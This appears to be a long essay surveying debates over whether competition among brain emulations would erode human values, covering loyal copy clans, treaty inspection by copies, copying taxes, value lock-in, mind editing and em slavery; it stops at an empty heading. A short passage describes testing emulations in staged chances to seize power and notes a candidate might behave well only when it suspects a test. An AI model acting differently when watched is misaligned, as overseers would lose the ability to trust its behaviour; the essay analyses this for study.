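In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argued that property rights, contracts and trade would secure most of the gains that Shulman attributes to superorganisms. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land yielded too little, and more efficient farmers often displaced them without any devotion on either side. An emulation can even agree, before it exists, to start with certain resources and to have its life end when it can no longer pay. Hanson expected some selection for people who accept such terms peacefully, but much less than loyal devotion would require. Clans would need property rights anyway to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving their members, and extending the same rules to dealings within the clan would take little extra effort.

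Contracts work less well with copies that live only briefly. A copy with an hour to live has no future wages to lose and no reputation to protect. The hardware's owner can switch the copy off on time but cannot make it work well until then. In a footnote to his 1994 paper, Hanson mentions a rule that would hold all copies responsible for what any one of them does, with fines that families could insure against. Such a fine restrains a short-lived copy only if it cares about the rest of its clan. Modest loyalty would be enough, however, and ordinary conscientiousness might work instead. The copy remembers agreeing to the job an hour ago, and a conscientious person will usually finish a job without supervision. Short lives therefore favour the reliable people in Hanson's forecast at least as much as the self-sacrificing ones in Shulman's.

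Hanson also doubted that shared values could extend very far. Values are more uniform within one brain than across a family, and within a firm than across a nation. When the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values tend to diverge, and detecting and removing the differences can take a lot of resources. Even people with identical values may coordinate badly. He thought Shulman had shown, at most, that organisations of emulations might be somewhat larger than today's.

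Resetting copies would solve part of this problem. Hanson suspected that values are hard to separate from the rest of a mind, but a reset avoids the need to separate them because it restores the whole mind. However, the copy loses everything it has learned since it was saved, which is why Hanson expected a clan that relied on a single version to innovate much less. If a hundred copies work on different tasks, each will develop its own useful habits, and there may be no way to merge them into one mind. A clan that makes the best copy its next template loses the habits of the other ninety-nine, apart from whatever they wrote down. If it keeps all hundred copies, it also keeps a hundred slightly different outlooks. Frequent resets would therefore suit guard duty and routine legal searches better than research or management.

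Another of Hanson's arguments is weaker. He reasoned that genetic and cultural evolution have long fitted human minds to loyal teams, so making people even more loyal would weaken some other trait, perhaps mental agility. But our ancestors' most closely related teammates were usually siblings, parents and children. Apart from identical twins, nobody has worked alongside genetically identical people, let alone people with the same memories, so natural selection has hardly acted on loyalty among copies. The cells of a body share almost all their genes, and they routinely die for the benefit of the body.

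In a note added to his post, Hanson accepted that for each range of tasks there would be an efficient scale at which all the workers were copies of one intensely trained emulation. Those workers would agree on values more easily and so coordinate a bit better. He and Shulman therefore agree on more than Hanson's tone suggests. Acceptance of deletion would spread on either account, since Hanson expects most of the ems running at any moment to be spurs. Loyalty within a firm or a trade is also plausible, but loyalty across a nation or the world is much less certain, because it depends on the growth race or the war going as Shulman imagines. All of this is armchair reasoning, and *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) still describes worlds of many competing minds, including Hanson's, as "fairly underexplored".

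### Loyal copies as a world police

Shulman thought superorganisms could also end the competition. A government could staff its army, police and civil service with billions of copies of one tested emulation, and replace each copy before its convictions could change. It could also assign a copy to watch each resident. Such a government could ban weapons of mass destruction, restrict experiments on emulations or limit their reproduction. It could protect a liberal democratic constitution or set up a permanent tyranny.

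Two such governments could enforce a treaty even if they distrusted each other. Copies from both ruling clans would serve together on inspection teams, running inside an open-source program that protected them from tampering. Every member would see the same information and have an independent way to raise the alarm. Their messages would be short and public, to prevent coded communication. The teams would also revert regularly to their saved states, so a country could admit them without fearing that they would use its secrets against it. As more clans joined, the arrangement could grow into a *singleton*, a single decision-making order with effective control over the world. The physical computer seems the most likely weak point, since inspectors who exist as software depend on its inputs, which the host country might be able to falsify.

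A clan that would lose its hardware if it fell behind could hardly refuse an alteration that raised output, even one that might cause insanity or change its members' values. Shulman feared that this pressure could eventually lead to the loss of human concerns that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had forecast.

A singleton could prevent further selection but would not automatically undo earlier selection. A clan that doubles every month grows from one copy to a billion in two and a half years, so a treaty that took humans three years to negotiate might preserve the values of a population that almost nobody would have chosen.

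### Choosing the first emulations

Because of this danger, Shulman suggested carefully selecting, testing and cultivating the first emulations to shape their character. If benevolent people founded the early clans, the superorganisms and the singleton that grew out of them might stay closer to human values. The first emulations might also influence what replaced them. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon described emulation as an unstable stage that might still help people build safe artificial intelligence.

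Testing emulations would be easier than testing biological humans. Examiners could put copies of one candidate through a thousand staged situations, including some in which she believed she could seize power unnoticed. No copy would remember the earlier tests. However, a clever candidate might suspect that any such opportunity was a test, and someone who behaved well for a week might behave differently after a century in office.

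Selecting for benevolence would also leave fewer people to choose from when selecting for ability. If only 1,000 of 100,000 volunteers passed the character tests, and character were unrelated to ability, the best person left for a given task would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average instead of 4.4. Benevolent clans might fall further behind if they refused to run harmful experiments on themselves. Being first could make up for these disadvantages, but only if the people who paid for the first scans cared more about character than profit.

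Even an admirable founder has only one person's values, so a population descended from her might match humanity's average on some questions but would lack humanity's range. A coalition of many different founders would preserve more of that range, and so would a single ruling clan that used its power to keep copying open to everyone else. The clan's laws would then affect the population's values more than its own preferences would.

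### Limits and taxes on copying

Hanson argues that government limits on copying, without a singleton, may not solve even part of the problem, because uneven limits select for people who can get around them. If governments allowed more copies to those with political power, they would select for people good at winning and keeping power. Suppose a thousand clans are each allowed ten copies, and one secretly doubles in size every month. After ten months it will have 10,240 members, more than all the others combined. A hidden population of that size would need a lot of power and cooling, so inspectors might find it. Clans that cheated on a smaller scale might escape notice, and the limit would then select for mild dishonesty.

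Laws would also have to settle the status of a copy. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026), a paper on markets for AI agents, simulates three possible rules. Under one, a copy is a new supplier that owns its skill, does the work and receives the pay. Under another, the original owner keeps the skill and licenses it to a temporary worker that has no account and disappears after each task. Under the third, the copy is a recognised successor to the original. The simulation shows only that a market could run under any of these rules, and the copies in it have no wish to survive. Legal protection for emulations could end up strengthening selection for self-sacrifice. If every copy had the right to refuse deletion, clans whose members routinely waived that right would gain an advantage. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to forbid copies to waive it.

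Enforcement was also a central problem in Hanson's email debate with James Hughes, published as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007). Hanson imagined that the hardware for one emulation costs $1 a year and that regulation has raised the legal wage to $100. John Smith wants to start a business with 10,000 employees, which would cost him $1 million a year if he obeyed the law. Instead, he could make 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 a year, plus the cost of hiding the computers, and his copies presumably wouldn't complain. To stop him, inspectors might have to check every computer that could run an emulation efficiently, or work out how many people any given product must require. Regulators would also have to prevent "free wage zones", so Hanson concluded that global governance would be necessary, and Hughes agreed.

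Hanson found it hard to imagine regulation raising wages to more than ten times their unregulated level. Hughes was more hopeful that enforcement would become affordable. He compared it with speeding, which police patrols cannot fully prevent at a reasonable cost but tracking devices could detect cheaply. Voters would then have to decide what speed limit they really wanted. He admitted that democracies can misuse these enforcement powers. Hughes also held that people who don't yet exist have no rights, so restricting copying wrongs nobody. Hanson thought it good to create lives worth living, so he counted the emulations that a high minimum wage would prevent as a loss.

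Some of the laws Hughes proposed would affect values more directly than a minimum wage. He wanted to limit the working week to 50 hours, ban drugs and chips that make workers loyal, and require every emulation to spend at least 30% of its computing time on unpaid pursuits of its own. Without a limit on hours, a lawyer who would happily work 100 hours a week could produce up to twice as much as an equally able one who would stop at 50. Under Hughes's limit, both would produce the same, and employers would have no reason to prefer copying the workaholic. Unlike a minimum wage, the limit would protect a moderate love of leisure, but workaholics would have the most to gain by breaking it. The ban on loyalty drugs and chips would be less effective, because employers could still choose people who were already loyal.

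In 1994 Hanson thought politicians would do better to tax copies and compensate those who would otherwise lose out than to ban copies. He warned that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only delay emulations until another country developed them. Even a world government might miss some copies, perhaps because their owners hid them with cryptography. A tax would slow the growth of total wealth, but wealth would still grow faster than it would without emulations. Hanson acknowledged that the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich if one counted each copy separately. He also thought that especially heavy taxes might be unwise, since emulations who felt shut out of society would be more likely to revolt.

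The effect of a tax on values would depend on its form. In the earlier example, lawyer D produces 1.3 units a day for 13 in pay, so D can charge 10 per unit, a third of C's price of 30. A flat tax of 20 a day on every copy would raise D's price to 25.4 and C's to 50, so C would cost only about twice as much as D. Output would matter more relative to willingness to accept low pay, but D would still get all the work. For C to compete, the tax would have to fall only on large clans and reach 26 a day on each of D's copies, twice the copy's pay. For A, who wants 100, to compete, it would have to reach 117. A tax high enough to restore a wide range of values would also be extremely tempting to evade.

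David Brin, a novelist who commented on the debate, suggested that taxing rapid copying might favour emulations who invested heavily in a few offspring, as humans do. He also proposed that the owners of the hardware could make the virtual world so complex and varied that a careful upbringing would give offspring an advantage. If that worked, competition would favour parental care and fewer rules would need enforcing, but Brin gave no details of how to design such a world.

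### Whether control could last

A singleton would also have to keep its own values from changing. William MacAskill thinks future technology could make this possible (*Persistent Path-Dependence*, Forethought, 2025). A dominant power could train an AI to enforce a constitution, store copies of the AI in several places, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. Emulation could also preserve a ruler's values. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. Rulers could start with temporary control, because ten secure years might give them the means to secure another twenty, and those twenty another forty.

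MacAskill is not confident that such events will happen, but he thinks they are likely enough to matter. He draws on *AGI and lock in*, which Shulman wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel. They argue that institutions run by artificial intelligence could faithfully pursue a wide variety of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

Hanson had objected to similar claims when MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* came out in 2022. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he pointed out that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, but their values often change a great deal, and that software can last forever but still deteriorates. MacAskill had called for institutions strong enough to limit competition between values while humanity deliberated about which were best. Hanson replied that such institutions might themselves lock in values permanently,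 which was the outcome MacAskill feared.

Reloading an original is a better safeguard than anything available to the organisations Hanson mentions, since no firm or nation has been able to consult an unchanged copy of its founder. But a restored founder would know nothing of what had happened since the last save, and whoever explained it could choose what to leave out. The people in power would also have to accept the founder's verdict. A stored mind could therefore preserve values very accurately without ensuring that anyone acted on them.

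In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi identifies three conditions that could stop competition from determining the future: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. If nothing else could stop it, the chance that competition determines the future is at least the chance that all three are absent. For example, someone who thinks each condition has a 50% chance of being absent, given that the earlier ones are absent, should put that chance at 12.5% or more. Assadi leaves open how bad such a future would be, and warns that it may be impossible to prevent and that trying may create other serious risks.

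The third condition matters for Shulman's argument about rival states. A country that nobody could conquer could keep its ban on disposable copies even if its neighbour's economy were six times as large. Its inhabitants could keep their values, but they would make up a shrinking share of the world's population.

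## Evolutionary theory: whether competition would remove leisure, love and consciousness

Nick Bostrom's 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution* examines the loss of human concerns that Shulman feared. Bostrom argued that evolution favours whatever reproduces best under the conditions of the time, and that some of what people value most may have helped their ancestors only because of conditions that could end. He therefore rejected the comforting idea that evolution will go on producing things worth having because it has already produced intelligence, friendship and art.

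Displays that are hard to fake are the clearest case. Dancing well or talking wittily shows health or intelligence, and may win mates and allies. If people evolved to enjoy dancing and joking for this reason, the enjoyment was useful only because other people judged them by such displays. An employer who has tested a thousand copies of a worker already knows how clever she is, and being witty takes time she could spend working.

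Bostrom described two ways competition could go badly, and Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, quotes from both. In one, people reproduce by copying themselves, and hardware goes to whoever earns the most. Bostrom lists humour, love, games, art, sex, friendship and parenting among the things that give life meaning, and asks why anyone should expect them to stay useful. The most successful workers might do nothing but "non-stop high-intensity drudgery" to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

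In the other scenario, people hand their thinking over to outside programs. Someone who can buy arithmetic when they need it doesn't have to know how to do it. The same goes for language, and eventually for personal decisions, which a program could make after scanning the buyer's goals. Each purchase is sensible, but after enough of them no conscious experience remains. Complete outsourcing might leave nobody to hold values, whereas the drudges would still hold some, however narrow.

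Sotala compares both outcomes to a 1967 experiment. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to make copies, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and kept repeating this. After 74 generations the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220, because it no longer needed the instructions for a protein coat and shorter strands copied themselves faster. The experiment shows how quickly competition can strip out a part that has become useless, but not which human traits would become useless in emulations. The strands also varied because of copying errors, whereas an emulation's file can be copied exactly.

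Competition has served people fairly well so far, which looks like evidence against Bostrom. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) grants that it has been a major force for progress, since firms compete to make things cheaper and scientists compete to find out what is true, but warns of "value erosion" if people hand more and more of society's functions to AI systems. *The Darwinian Honeymoon*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests why the good period might come first. Growth is good for a kind of creature as long as the easiest way to grow is to employ it and satisfy its wants. The post's example is chickens, which had tolerable lives on small farms until farmers learned to keep them healthy enough in crowded sheds.

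One participant in *Superintelligence 18* suspected that progress looks like progress only because the winners judge it by their own values. Another replied that people have always wanted long life and good health, and that any pharaoh would have envied painless dentistry. The second participant is surely right about the past, but the honeymoon argument also predicts that life has improved up to now, so the improvement does little to show which view of the future is correct.

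### Moods chosen by owners

Bostrom returned to the subject in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a section on life in an "algorithmic economy". Part of that section appeared online as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017). He warns readers not to guess how emulations would feel by imagining themselves in the same job. Owners could adjust a worker's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, so her mood would depend on which mood was most profitable.

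People today are mostly happy, averaging 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4 in worldwide surveys. Bostrom doubts that this is strong evidence about emulations, because cheerfulness may have evolved partly as another display of health and good prospects. He doesn't claim to know which mood would be most profitable in most jobs. It might be an anxious determination to avoid mistakes, or it might be joyful eagerness, in which case the emulation economy could be close to paradise.

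Control over mood would also give owners some control over values. If an owner increases a lawyer's pleasure in drafting contracts and reduces her pleasure in company, the lawyer will probably come to want more contract work and less company, even if she began with ordinary tastes.

Bostrom thinks the risk to consciousness is greatest with artificial intelligence that isn't modelled on a brain, but that emulations could also lose consciousness gradually as successive enhancements took them further from their original form. He describes the possible result as "a Disneyland with no children", a society of economic miracles with nobody there to benefit.

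The philosopher Susan Schneider has suggested another reason superintelligent machines might lack consciousness, which is that everything would be easy for them. Similarly, people drive a familiar road almost automatically and pay close attention only when something goes wrong. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel replies in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) that competition would keep life difficult, since each machine would face rivals as capable as itself. He adds that evolution often rewards cooperation, that competition between groups might favour loyalty and companionship, and that sexual selection might favour artistic taste or benevolence.

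Loyalty and companionship could plausibly help emulations in this way. Artistic taste is less likely to help, because emulations that reproduce by copying have no mates to impress. Schwitzgebel gives a good reason to expect hard problems, but nobody knows whether solving them requires consciousness.

### Alexander's prediction

Scott Alexander is much less hesitant than Bostrom. In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), he was "pretty sure" that harsh competition would remove everything that did not contribute directly to output, including love, family, art and hobbies. His prediction depends on minds being able to edit themselves and each other.

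Two years later, in his Slate Star Codex review of Hanson's book, Alexander described how the editing might go. Hanson had written that ems might suppress their sexuality with adjustments similar to castration, perhaps ones that could be switched on and off. Alexander, a psychiatrist, pointed out that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already suppress sexuality. He expected ems to be adjusted this way "about ten minutes" after they arrived.

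Stimulants would come next. Their main drawbacks today are addiction and damage to health, but an emulation has no body to damage, and its owner can restore an earlier copy if its mind is harmed. Technicians could also limit the effect to the brain regions needed for concentration. If a lawyer began to wonder about philosophy while drafting a contract, her employer would keep her and raise her dose until she could think only about the contract during working hours.

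The last of Alexander's adjustments is control of the brain's reward centres. An emulation that controlled its own reward centres could feel content whatever its job was like. If its employer controlled them, it would want whatever the employer rewarded. Hanson had argued that slavery would be rare among emulations because free workers are more productive and cost little more. Alexander answered that a slave is far better off than a worker whose boss controls what she enjoys, and low wages do not protect workers from that control.

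Alexander places such workers partway along a path to the "Ascended Economy", an idea he takes from the writer Nick Land. A company that makes batteries for electric cars might replace its staff with robots, its inventor with an algorithm and its chief executive with a program. Banks run by other programs might then replace its shareholders, and its batteries might go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Each step raises profits, but eventually the economy produces plenty without producing it for anyone. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between this economy and one full of emulations who can think only about their tasks.

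Research on such adjustments would also be profitable. A commenter on Hanson's blog pointed out that an em who did the same work with 10% less computing power could take over an industry. If its copies paid 5% of their wages as a licence fee, the researchers who made the adjustment would collect 5% of that industry's wages until somebody found a better adjustment.

### Hanson's reply from function

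Hanson answered in *Alexander on Age of Em*, using Alexander as his example. Alexander had a demanding full-time job and still found time to write long, careful essays. Hanson doubted that Alexander would be much more productive if he took drugs that made him forget sex and stopped his mind from wandering. He thought there would be demand in an em economy for many copies of Alexander more or less as he was.

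Hanson argues that human habits and mental abilities exist because they once helped people compete, so repairing them and putting them to new uses is cheaper than discarding them. Breaks raise output, apparently whether or not the worker is well motivated. People whose minds wander neglect the task at hand but may notice hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to those who build relationships and understand office politics. Love and sex help people form and maintain such relationships.

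As Bostrom had already argued, the fact that a trait helped foragers is weak evidence that it will help emulated lawyers. Hanson's examples from present-day offices are stronger evidence, but they are limited because everyone in those offices needs rest and company. Someone who neglects friends today may do badly because their colleagues want friendship, and this disadvantage would shrink if the colleagues stopped wanting it.

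Hanson's argument requires friendship to make up for the working time it takes. Suppose an em spends one of its twelve working hours each day with friends. The friendship increases total output only if it raises output in the other eleven hours by more than about 9%. Even then, competition will preserve it only if no substitute provides the same benefit in less time. If an adjustment gives the same 9% and takes no time, ems who accept it and give up the hour with friends will produce about 9% more than those who keep their friends.

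"Repurposing" would also change some values. Hanson expects most ems to identify strongly with their particular job and team. If ems felt for a work team what people now feel for a husband or a child, competition would not have removed their capacity for love, but they would care about very different things from humanity today.

### Evidence on breaks

Hanson writes, in a passage of his book that Alexander quotes, that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% for each minute of work, and that each minute of rest restores about 1%. At these rates, someone who worked eight hours without stopping would average about 76% of their best. Resting for six minutes after every hour would raise the average to about 88%, even counting the breaks as zero output.

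Experiments on short breaks have found less. *Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) combined 22 samples totaling 2,335 people. Each study compared people who took breaks of up to ten minutes with a control group. Breaks made people feel more energetic by 0.36 standard deviations and less tired by 0.35. The estimated effect on performance, from 15 samples and 1,132 people, was only 0.16 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. An effect of that size would mean that the average person in the break group did better than about 56% of the control group. Performance clearly improved only in less demanding tasks, and longer breaks helped more. Albulescu and colleagues conclude that recovery from very draining work may take more than ten minutes.

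People can also feel that a break has improved their work when it hasn't. In *Influence of Intraoperative Active and Passive Breaks in Simulated Minimally Invasive Procedures*, breaks did not change measured performance on any of six simulated surgical tasks. Yet 17 of the 21 participants thought resting had improved their physical performance, and 13 thought the same of breaks with exercise.

Other studies are more favourable to Hanson. *Hybrid framework of fatigue* cites a review in which breaks of less than three minutes improved performance on continuous mental work. *The Impact of Physiological and Psychological Fatigue on Work Efficiency* found that people needed about seven minutes to recover from half an hour of sorting parcels, and that longer rests were associated with higher average efficiency. In *Shift Schedule With Fewer Short Daily Rest Periods and Sickness Absence*, a randomised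 trial among health workers, halving the number of short rests between shifts reduced sick leave. The estimated saving was about $213,600 over five months for 344 workers.

Much of this benefit would not apply to emulations, who have no muscles to tire and don't fall ill. Instead of resting when mentally tired, they could be replaced every hour by fresh copies, as Shulman proposed. On Hanson's figures, this would raise average performance to 97%, about a tenth higher than that of a worker who takes breaks.

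Even if breaks help people as much as Hanson thinks, competition might still eliminate most breaks in short, repeatable jobs. Breaks are more likely to survive in management or research, where a worker's value depends on remembering earlier work. The emulations with the longest memories would then keep some time off, and perhaps a liking for it.

### Wandering minds

A wandering mind could help in two ways, by resting the brain or by producing ideas. The first suggestion is an old one. *Hybrid framework of fatigue* describes how the psychologist Arthur Bills studied "mental blocks", reactions that took more than twice a person's average time, and interpreted them as brief enforced rests that keep performance up. But laboratory studies find that performance becomes less steady and reactions slow down as a long task goes on, so if lapses are rests, they don't restore people fully. Bills's account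 does not explain this decline well.

Hanson doesn't estimate how often a wandering mind finds a hidden problem or simply loses time. The balance probably depends on the job. An employer who removed wandering thoughts from a physicist might lose valuable discoveries. The employer would risk much less with a copy who checks invoices for an hour and then ends, especially since the copy's ideas would disappear with it unless it wrote them down.

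### Choosing people and altering them

Hanson and Alexander are partly describing different processes. Employers can choose which existing people to copy, or they can alter the people they choose. Choosing can make a rare kind of person very common, but it can't produce a kind that doesn't exist. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a mathematical model of competing AI populations, in which a missing type, even the fastest-growing one, stays missing unless something other than selection introduces it.

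An employer looking for a rare combination of traits would soon run out of candidates. It might want someone in the lowest 1% of people for each of five traits: sexual desire, interest in art, need for company, tendency to daydream and desire for children. If these traits were unrelated, only one person in ten billion would qualify, or fewer than one person on Earth. Some of the traits probably go together, so the true number would be higher, but the employer also needs someone who is good at the job. If it could instead adjust all five traits successfully, it could start with the best lawyer available and keep all her talent.

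Choosing among emulations without altering their minds therefore leads to something like Hanson's forecast, a population of hard-working people who still have friends, tastes and stray thoughts. The outcome Alexander forecast requires altering the minds themselves. Choice and alteration can also work together, as in the experiments on copies that Shulman expected clans to run.

Hanson (2016) and Rafal Smigrodzki disagreed on an online discussion list about how far anyone could alter a mind. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson compared the brain to tangled, decades-old financial software that survives only in machine-readable form and that nobody could easily simplify. Smigrodzki thought brains were much more orderly, with separate modules that grow from a small number of principles. He pointed out that a few hundred electrodes and some software can already bypass the cerebellum and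 spinal cord and move a limb. Hanson replied that this one result did not show that the brain is more modular than ordinary software.

Hanson is probably right that a tangled brain would be hard to redesign, but Alexander's first steps don't require redesigning it. Doctors could prescribe Paxil without fully understanding how the brain produces desire. Hanson himself allows that ems might enlarge or shrink particular brain regions. Suppressing a trait crudely is much easier than removing it while keeping everything it contributes to the rest of the mind.

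Suppose a technician suppresses a manager's capacity for romantic love. If the same circuits help her to care about her staff, she becomes a worse manager, and her employer will go back to the saved version. Otherwise, the change spreads. A short trial might miss some of the damage, because a manager without close relationships could do well for a month and break down after ten years. But at a thousand times human speed, ten years of her life take less than four days, so employers could run long trials quickly if they were willing to pay for the hardware.

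Speed also makes Hanson's reply less reassuring. He expects the age of em to last only a year or two, but ems running at a thousand times human speed would experience that as one or two thousand years, with researchers at work throughout. He limited his claim about thoughtless workers to the early part of the era and said he could offer no long-term assurances. He expects the most entrenched features of human minds to last longest, including those that support social interaction and those that people share with most mammals. On this view, friendship should outlast an interest in art. Sexual desire is harder to predict, because other mammals share it but drugs can already suppress it.

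Anders Sandberg admits in his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that good tools for analysing such scenarios don't yet exist. He suggests looking for the smallest change in Hanson's assumptions that would radically change the outcome. For friendship, a likely candidate is removing a worker's need for company without reducing her ability to understand and persuade people. Many people are socially skilled and need little company, so the need and the skill are at least partly separable. An employer might achieve much of the effect by choosing such people.

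The loss of consciousness would be harder to detect than any of these changes. An em who no longer cares for friends can say so, and its employer can measure the effect on its work. If an adjustment ended experience but left behaviour unchanged, the em would still describe itself as conscious, and no productivity trial would reveal the difference.

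## The history of forced labour: whether owners would choose docile minds

An employer who can test copies at will could test them for obedience as well as output, and Bryan Caplan's forecast of docile slaves assumes that most would. Records of slavery show what owners paid for, how they made people work and whom they freed, so there is more evidence for checking this forecast than for most claims about emulations.

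### Caplan's argument

Hanson often reasons that ems will behave as ordinary people do, but he also expects employers to copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (June 2016), Caplan asked why employers wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers selflessly and without complaint. He set out his reasons in five steps a month later.

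Caplan thinks empathy evolved mainly to help humans cooperate with each other, and that people feel only a little of it for other animals. He concludes that most people would not see ems as human, and neither would the law. He adds that humans would at first decide whose brains to copy and what situation each copy woke up in. Without moral or legal barriers, he argues, they would do whatever profited them, and slavery would be one of the options.

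The third and fourth steps concern information. Caplan holds that owners have only one selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves: they don't know how much each worker can do. In his example, an owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill nine slaves in ten. But the owner of an em could make a few dozen copies, tell them to excel or die, and see what they achieved. The owner could then demand the same of every later copy and inflict horrible pain on any that fell short.

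Caplan sees little reason for this control to loosen. Kindness would cost more as the number of ems grew, and owners would have little fear of an organised revolt because they would have bred ems for docility, as farmers have bred livestock. He applies all this to "a large majority" of ems. He also doubts that ems would be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome, in which humans are rich and safe and nobody suffers.

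Caplan predicts both that emulations would be enslaved and that they would be selected for docility, and either could be right without the other. Owners might enslave talented, defiant people and control them by force, or employers might hire mostly docile people who were free to leave. The prediction about docility matters more for the values of the population.

### Hanson's answer

Hanson replied that most people in history were not slaves, even where competition was strong, and that slaves were not known for outstanding productivity. He thought threats of pain helped only with the most routine physical work. He took the few hundred most productive people alive as the best guide to ems, and asked who would expect torture to make them more productive in the long run. Caplan said he would, if they weren't free to quit. He thought we could learn little about motivating people who can't resign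 from research on those who can. His main example was the Soviet nuclear programme, whose scientists built a bomb quickly while fearing execution. He agreed that Soviet and Nazi camps produced little, but thought their purpose was to crush enemies.

The Soviet physicists are a weak example. American physicists had already built a bomb without any such threat, and Soviet spies had passed on much of what the Americans learned. The case shows that frightened people can do difficult work, but not that fear made them better at it.

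In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson treats control over a worker's pain, actions and income as three separate rights, which owners and workers have divided in different ways.

| Arrangement | How it works | Where Hanson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | The owner directs the work closely and often threatens or inflicts pain | Galleys, mines, cotton fields |
| Mixed control | The worker decides many details, rarely suffers pain and keeps some income or status | Domestic service and complex jobs |
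| Debt | The worker makes payments but mostly chooses the job and the home | Many slaves in southern US cities |
| Ransom | The worker or the worker's associates buy the rights back, often on credit | Slaves whose associates could motivate them better than an owner |

Only full control resembles the life that Caplan describes. Hanson thinks full control would suit a few em jobs, but that most would be too complex for it. For the complex jobs, he expects mixed control or debt to work better, and he sees no large gain from adding slavery, which damages motivation.

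Debt may offer less protection than Hanson suggests. By his own figures, about 0.3% of the world's people are in slavery today, mostly through debt bondage. According to The ASEAN Post's *The slavery incentive*, settlers in colonial Spanish America got round legal bans on slavery with debt peonage and with "just wars" that let them enslave captives, because slavery was too profitable for the law to contain. An em that owed money for its hardware and couldn't move without its creditor's consent might be legally free but unable to quit.

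Hanson's own explanation of why slavery was rare also weakens his point. Most slaves were captives taken in war. Their numbers usually dwindled between wars, because interest rates were too high for owners to profit from raising a child for years before it could work. The US South was unusual in having low interest rates and long periods of peace, and owners there did raise slaves from birth. Slavery was therefore rare partly because slaves were expensive to obtain. Copying would remove that obstacle, since an em needs no upbringing. Hanson concedes that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single productive em could fill every job for which slavery was efficient.

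Hanson has a better reply to Caplan's second step. He points out in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so either the first people scanned would expect decent treatment or someone would have to kill them against their will. Owners could not just choose whichever brains they wanted. This protection might last only until somebody stole a file or a government changed its laws, but it makes a slave economy much less likely at first.

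### What docility is worth

Hanson found no data on docility among slaves. The closest evidence in his review comes from prices in the US South, where buyers paid more for slaves with artisan skills and for slaves whose sellers guaranteed that they were healthy and would not run away. The premium for that guarantee is only a rough measure of what owners would pay for a docile character, because people had other reasons to stay, including fear and attachment to their families.

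Hanson found in present-day personality research that docility belongs to a group of traits called passivity. Passive people tend to be more neurotic, somewhat more agreeable and less open to new experience. Neurotic people are generally less productive, so choosing for docility alone might produce anxious, mediocre workers. An owner with billions of people to choose from could look for someone both docile and calm, but would have fewer candidates.

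In *Robin's Turing Test*, Caplan thought it obvious that owners would want docile slaves, because torturing and frightening people into compliance costs money. That is why slave owners sent rebellious people to "breakers", whose job was to make them submit. He thought emulation would be a quicker way to get the same result.

Hanson replied in *My Caplan Turing Test* that docility could be such a high priority only if ems rebelled often and caused large losses. Docility also seems poorly suited to work that requires creativity, initiative or persuasion. Slaves would therefore be at a large disadvantage to free workers, because defiant slaves would rebel and extremely docile ones would do uninspired work.

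Suppose two enslaved lawyers each cost 10 a day to run. One is docile and produces 1.2 units of work a day, so each unit costs 8.33. The other produces 1.3 units but would sabotage her cases if nobody watched her. The owner should prefer the docile lawyer only if guarding the other costs more than 0.83 a day, about 8% of her running cost. Even infrequent rebellion could impose a cost that large.

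A free lawyer who produced 1.3 units a day and accepted 10.5 a day would charge 8.08 a unit and undercut the docile slave. But lawyer D from the earlier example, who produces the same amount and wants 13, would charge 10 and lose the work to the slave. Hanson's reply therefore works only if some very able people will work for little more than their running costs. He expects such people to exist, but their attitude to pay would be unusual, so competition would still select partly for values even if his reply defeats Caplan's argument.

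### Five random pages

Hanson thought most of his book would still hold even if Caplan were right about docility, so he challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan drew only from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, and got pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336. He accepted several passages, including the claim that copying whole teams would help productive firms displace others quickly. He rejected others because they assume that ems have lives of their own. In his view, robot-like ems would not form clans, since they would belong to their owners' teams, and would never make excuses to avoid work. Hanson expected the human share of wealth to shrink, but Caplan expected humans to keep all of it, since ems would own nothing. After the check, Caplan was inclined to lower his assessment of Hanson from at least 90% wrong to "only 80% wrong".

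Hanson reached a lower figure in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*. He counted 23 quoted passages and set aside four: two that he thought Caplan had misread, one that Caplan couldn't judge, and one where they disagreed only about a word. Of the remaining 19, Caplan had accepted seven and rejected 12, or 63%. Six of the 12 rejections depended on the assumption that ems would be robot-like. Without it, Hanson said, Caplan would find him only 31% wrong. That figure counts all six passages as agreements. Leaving them out gives six rejections in 13, or 46%.

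Two more rejections depended on ems owning nothing. So by Hanson's count, eight of the 19 depended on whether ems were docile or enslaved, which is more than he had implied when he proposed the test. The other disputes were about topics like computer viruses and the size of cities. None of this helps to decide whether owners would choose docile people. On that question, Hanson asked Caplan to name any highly productive workers who were robot-like in his sense, or to cite research that found such workers productive, and Caplan did neither.

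### Effort and care

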